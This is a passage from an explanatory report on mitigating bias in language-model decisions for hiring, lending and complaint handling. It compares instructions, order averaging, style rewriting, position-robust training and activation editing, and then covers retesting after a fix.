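Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave to the blind version, which left out race and gender. The gaps between groups mostly narrowed, so the instructions would have looked partly successful in an audit that only compared groups. But the instructions also changed how lenient the models were with everyone. Both models answered "yes" more readily when told to ignore race and gender than when given the blind version.

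The model sometimes overcorrected. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men of all four races by an average of 0.67, but when asked what it would decide without knowing the applicant's gender or race, it favoured women by 1.95.

The redacted copy failed because the model could still see the original earlier in the conversation, so redaction has to happen before the model reads the case. The researchers also let the models send a redacted case to a new instance of themselves, and the models mostly accepted that instance's answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 did this only 24 per cent of the time, and a third of its redacted cases still contained gendered pronouns. It is safer for the deployer's own software to redact the file and open a new session.

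An instruction that works in a simple test may also fail in real use. Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions and found gaps in interview rates close to zero when the prompts were short. When they added a company's name and location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points instead of 2. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having the models reason before deciding removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought them back.

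The company description came from Meta and included phrases praising diversity. The models' preference for Black candidates was about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases, so they don't seem to explain it.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The preference for women shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but grew in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers concluded that the instruction made no meaningful difference overall. In Tan and colleagues' study of 18 models, asking for reasons tended to increase bias, though the effect varied from model to model.

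### Swapping the order and averaging

A deployer can remove much of a position effect without changing the model by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between Ann and Ben, and it picks Ann with a probability of 80 per cent when she is first and 40 per cent when she is second. The average is 60 per cent, so the model favours Ann, although the order also affects its choice. If the model picks Cara over Dan 70 per cent of the time when she is first and 30 per cent when she is second, the average is 50 per cent, so it favours neither of them once the effect of order is averaged out.

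Many models return only a choice, and the employer then has to interpret the two answers together:

| Answer with Ann first | Answer with Ben first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | Stable preference for Ann |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |
| Ann | Ben | The order decided, so there is no stable preference |
| Ann | Tie | The answers disagree, and any preference for Ann is weak |

The employer can break a stable tie by drawing lots. If the model's choice depended on the order of the résumés, drawing lots is fairer than taking whoever was listed first, but it may not be the best choice because the candidates may not be equal. The models in Roy and colleagues' study often failed to pick a clearly stronger résumé in one of the two orders. A person could compare the candidates instead.

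Zarei and colleagues tried to make model judges more consistent by letting them declare a tie and having them write an analysis of both summaries before comparing them on four criteria, including fluency. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders of the summaries by 44 to 65 per cent, depending on the judge and the layout, compared with judging the same criteria without either change.

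The improvement looks smaller when compared with the simplest method, which asks for one overall winner and allows no ties. Disagreement was still lower in seven of eight settings, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article above the summaries, it rose from 28 to 36 per cent. The comparison is rough because one method gives a single verdict and the other gives four. Much of the judges' consistency also came from declaring ties, which would be little help to an employer who needs a shortlist. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29 per cent of comparisons and called a tie both times in 51 to 67 per cent.

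Longer lists have too many orders to try them all, since even four candidates can appear in 24. A common shortcut is to rotate the list:

- A B C D
- B C D A
- C D A B
- D A B C

Rotating the list A, B, C, D puts each candidate in each place once, but A comes before B in three of the four lists. If the model favours whichever of the two it reads first, A still has an advantage over B. Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that a test using the same rotations can't detect the order effects that rotation doesn't remove.

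A better set of four orders is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each candidate still appears once in each place, and now comes before each rival exactly twice. Yuan and Yuan tested a balanced design of this kind on exam questions with six options. In all seven models, answers changed 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points less often than with rotation. On two models from 2026, the design removed 61 and 40 per cent of the order-related error that rotation had left, although that error was already small.

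Averaging over four orders requires four times as many queries as asking once. Khan and L suggest repeating only the questions where the model is unsure, but this misses some confident answers that depend on the order. Averaging also doesn't reduce the effect of a letter's casual tone, which stays the same in every position.

### Rewriting every case in one style

If a model favours educated writing, a deployer can have another model rewrite every case in the same style before the decision. Priest tested this on 500 complaints, each in 36 social styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 versions in plain, neutral, polite prose with events in chronological order. Its instructions were to preserve every fact, every request and how certain the writer sounded. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose the remedies.

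He also tested a variant that takes more computation. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version in three styles (plain, formal business and simple everyday), the systems judged each rewrite, and he averaged the results. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's gaps on a scale where no action counts as 0, a correction as 1 and a payment as 2.

| Gap between styles | As written | One standard style | Average of three |
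|---|---|---|---|
| College minus high school | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| High minus low social status | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Older minus younger | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Using one standard style reduced the education gap by 94 per cent and the status gap by 87 per cent. The remaining gaps could be zero, but the data don't establish this. The gaps in payment rates shrank less. The status gap fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points, and the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14.

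In Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps. An advantage of 0.015 for older writers became one of 0.012 for younger writers, and an advantage of 0.008 for college-educated writers became one of 0.007 for high-school graduates. Averaging over three styles brought both gaps, and the gap for social status, to within 0.001 of zero.

The rewriting left traces of the original style, which may help to explain the reversal. Social style explained 55 per cent of the variation in grammar scores before rewriting and 4 per cent afterwards, but its share of the variation in vocabulary scores fell only from 72 to 32 per cent.

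The systems still responded to the facts. Rewriting in one style left the difference in outcomes between Priest's strengthened and weakened complaints at 99 per cent of its original size for GPT-4o-mini and 102 per cent for Jev. With three styles, it was 96 per cent for both.

However, individual decisions did not become more stable. The average difference in outcome between two versions of the same complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Rewriting removes a consistent advantage for educated prose, but decisions probably still vary because the 36 rewrites of one complaint differ slightly in wording and the model reacts to those differences.

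Averaging over three styles lowered these differences by 18 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 19 per cent for Jev. Some of that reduction would occur even if the style never changed, because an average of three decisions varies less than a single decision. Complainants would hardly notice the improvement. Using the majority decision across the three styles reduced how often two versions of a complaint got different decisions about payment from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent for Jev.

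One rewrite costs about as much as the decision, and three rewrites cost three times as much. Rewriting can change facts, and at least one of two checking models found a material change in 6.5 per cent of the standardized texts. It also makes complaints less emotional, which can hide distress that would show a customer is vulnerable and needs help. Priest therefore recommends giving the standardized text only to the model and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

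In this experiment, the same model wrote the social styles, standardized them and made some of the decisions, so the method may work less well on letters from real people.

### Training the model to give the same answer

A deployer who can retrain a model can teach it to ignore the order of candidates. Khan and L found that training their small model on shuffled options worked as well as taking a vote over about four orders. Unlike the vote, which runs the model several times for each decision, this training adds no computation when the model is in use.

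*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* applies the idea to hiring. The researchers used records from a recruitment company, with 29,057 résumés and 1,198 jobs. Each prompt contained a job description and several résumés, only one of which belonged to a candidate the recruiter had approved. The training prompts had 4 résumés and the test prompts 15, because training on long prompts takes much more computing power. The researchers trained a six-billion-parameter model to find that candidate and made three changes to the usual method:

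1. They numbered the words of each résumé as if it came directly after the job description, so that no résumé was further away than another.
2. They let most words in a résumé draw only on that same résumé. Ten tokens at its start could draw on the whole prompt, which let the model compare candidates.
3. They gave the résumés random labels from a larger set during training, which prepared the model for longer lists and discouraged it from preferring "A".

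To measure the position effect, they moved the approved candidate through all 15 places. They scored the model 1 when it ranked this candidate first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. After ordinary training, the average score differed by 0.208 between the best and worst places. With the three changes, the difference was 0.014. The model also became more accurate, ranking the approved candidate first 80 per cent of the time instead of 70.

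The test was easier than many real shortlists because the other 14 résumés were chosen at random from those with no recorded match to the job. The method also treats the recruiters' choices as correct. If recruiters preferred polished résumés, the model could learn to prefer them too, wherever they appeared in the list.

The study also describes an approach that uses fewer resources and improves accuracy by exploiting the position effect. Software sorts the résumés by how similar their wording is to the job description and puts the closest matches at the top, where models tend to favour them. For the untrained model, this raised the share of correct first choices from 8 to 23 per cent. But it replaces one incidental attribute, position, with another, wording, and so penalizes qualified people who describe their skills in different words.

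A lender could try the same kind of training for tone by showing the model a casual and a formal version of each application, both labeled with the same correct answer. Neither study tested cues like tone.

### Editing the model's activations

Some methods change what a model computes while it reads, without retraining it. Karvonen and Marks used one to stop four open models from relying on race and gender. For race, it works as follows:

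1. The model reads texts about people with Black-associated and White-associated names, and the researchers average its activations for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages, after scaling, gives a direction *u* that represents race inside the model.
3. The researchers find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, a program moves each activation *v* to the midpoint:

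new activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other 7, the midpoint is 5, and the program shifts an activation at 6.5 back by 1.5. The activations for all résumés then have the same value along that direction. The program makes this adjustment for every token in every layer, and does the same for gender.

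With realistic prompts, the gaps in interview rates had reached 11 percentage points. After the edit, they were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using names in invented scenarios. This suggests the direction captures more than names.

The intervention lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Removing the direction altogether, a cruder method than moving activations to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

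Researchers can adjust the strength of such an edit. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) measures both bias and accuracy at a range of strengths, because a stronger correction can make the model worse at its task. Researchers can also use these edits to test whether information that seems to have no effect could still drive a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does this by pushing a model's activations towards one demographic group and counting how many credit decisions change.

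Activation editing needs a direction for each cue, so someone has to identify the cue first. Karvonen and Marks tested race only with Black and White candidates, and gender only with men and women. None of these studies tested removing tone, which may be harder. A direction that separates formal from casual prose could also carry information about clarity or expertise, and the edit would remove that too.

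### Retesting after a fix

The average effect alone can make a fix look better than it is. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 applications, each in a formal and a casual version. Before the fix, the model approves 45 applicants only in the formal version and 15 only in the casual version. Afterwards, it approves 30 only in each. The average effect of formal writing has fallen from 3 percentage points to zero, but the flip rate is still 6 per cent because writing style still changes the decision for 60 applicants.

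After applying a fix, the tester should repeat the whole test, including the positive control, and report both figures along with a new noise floor, since the fix may have changed how random the model is. The tester should also count refusals and invalid answers as outcomes, because otherwise the results would omit GPT-4o's 42 per cent.

Apart from the fix itself, the prompt and scoring have to stay the same in both tests, or the tester can't tell whether the fix or another change affected the result. Vohra and Ravikiran wrote alternative wordings of their instructions before collecting any data. This is a good precaution because it keeps a tester from choosing the wording that makes the fix look best. For order averaging, the retest should include orders that the fix doesn't use.

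Retests also need enough cases. When Priest repeated his comparison on 100 complaints, with all decisions made on one day, he estimated that the education gap fell by 0.004 and the status gap by 0.026, but either true reduction could have been zero. This neither contradicts nor confirms his main result. A tester should estimate the change itself, with a confidence interval, because an effect can lose statistical significance after a fix while hardly changing.

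The retest should also cover cues and groups that the fix did not target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which studied methods including instructions and activation edits, warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. The targeted bias can also reverse, as Jev's gaps did, so the retest has to check for effects in both directions.
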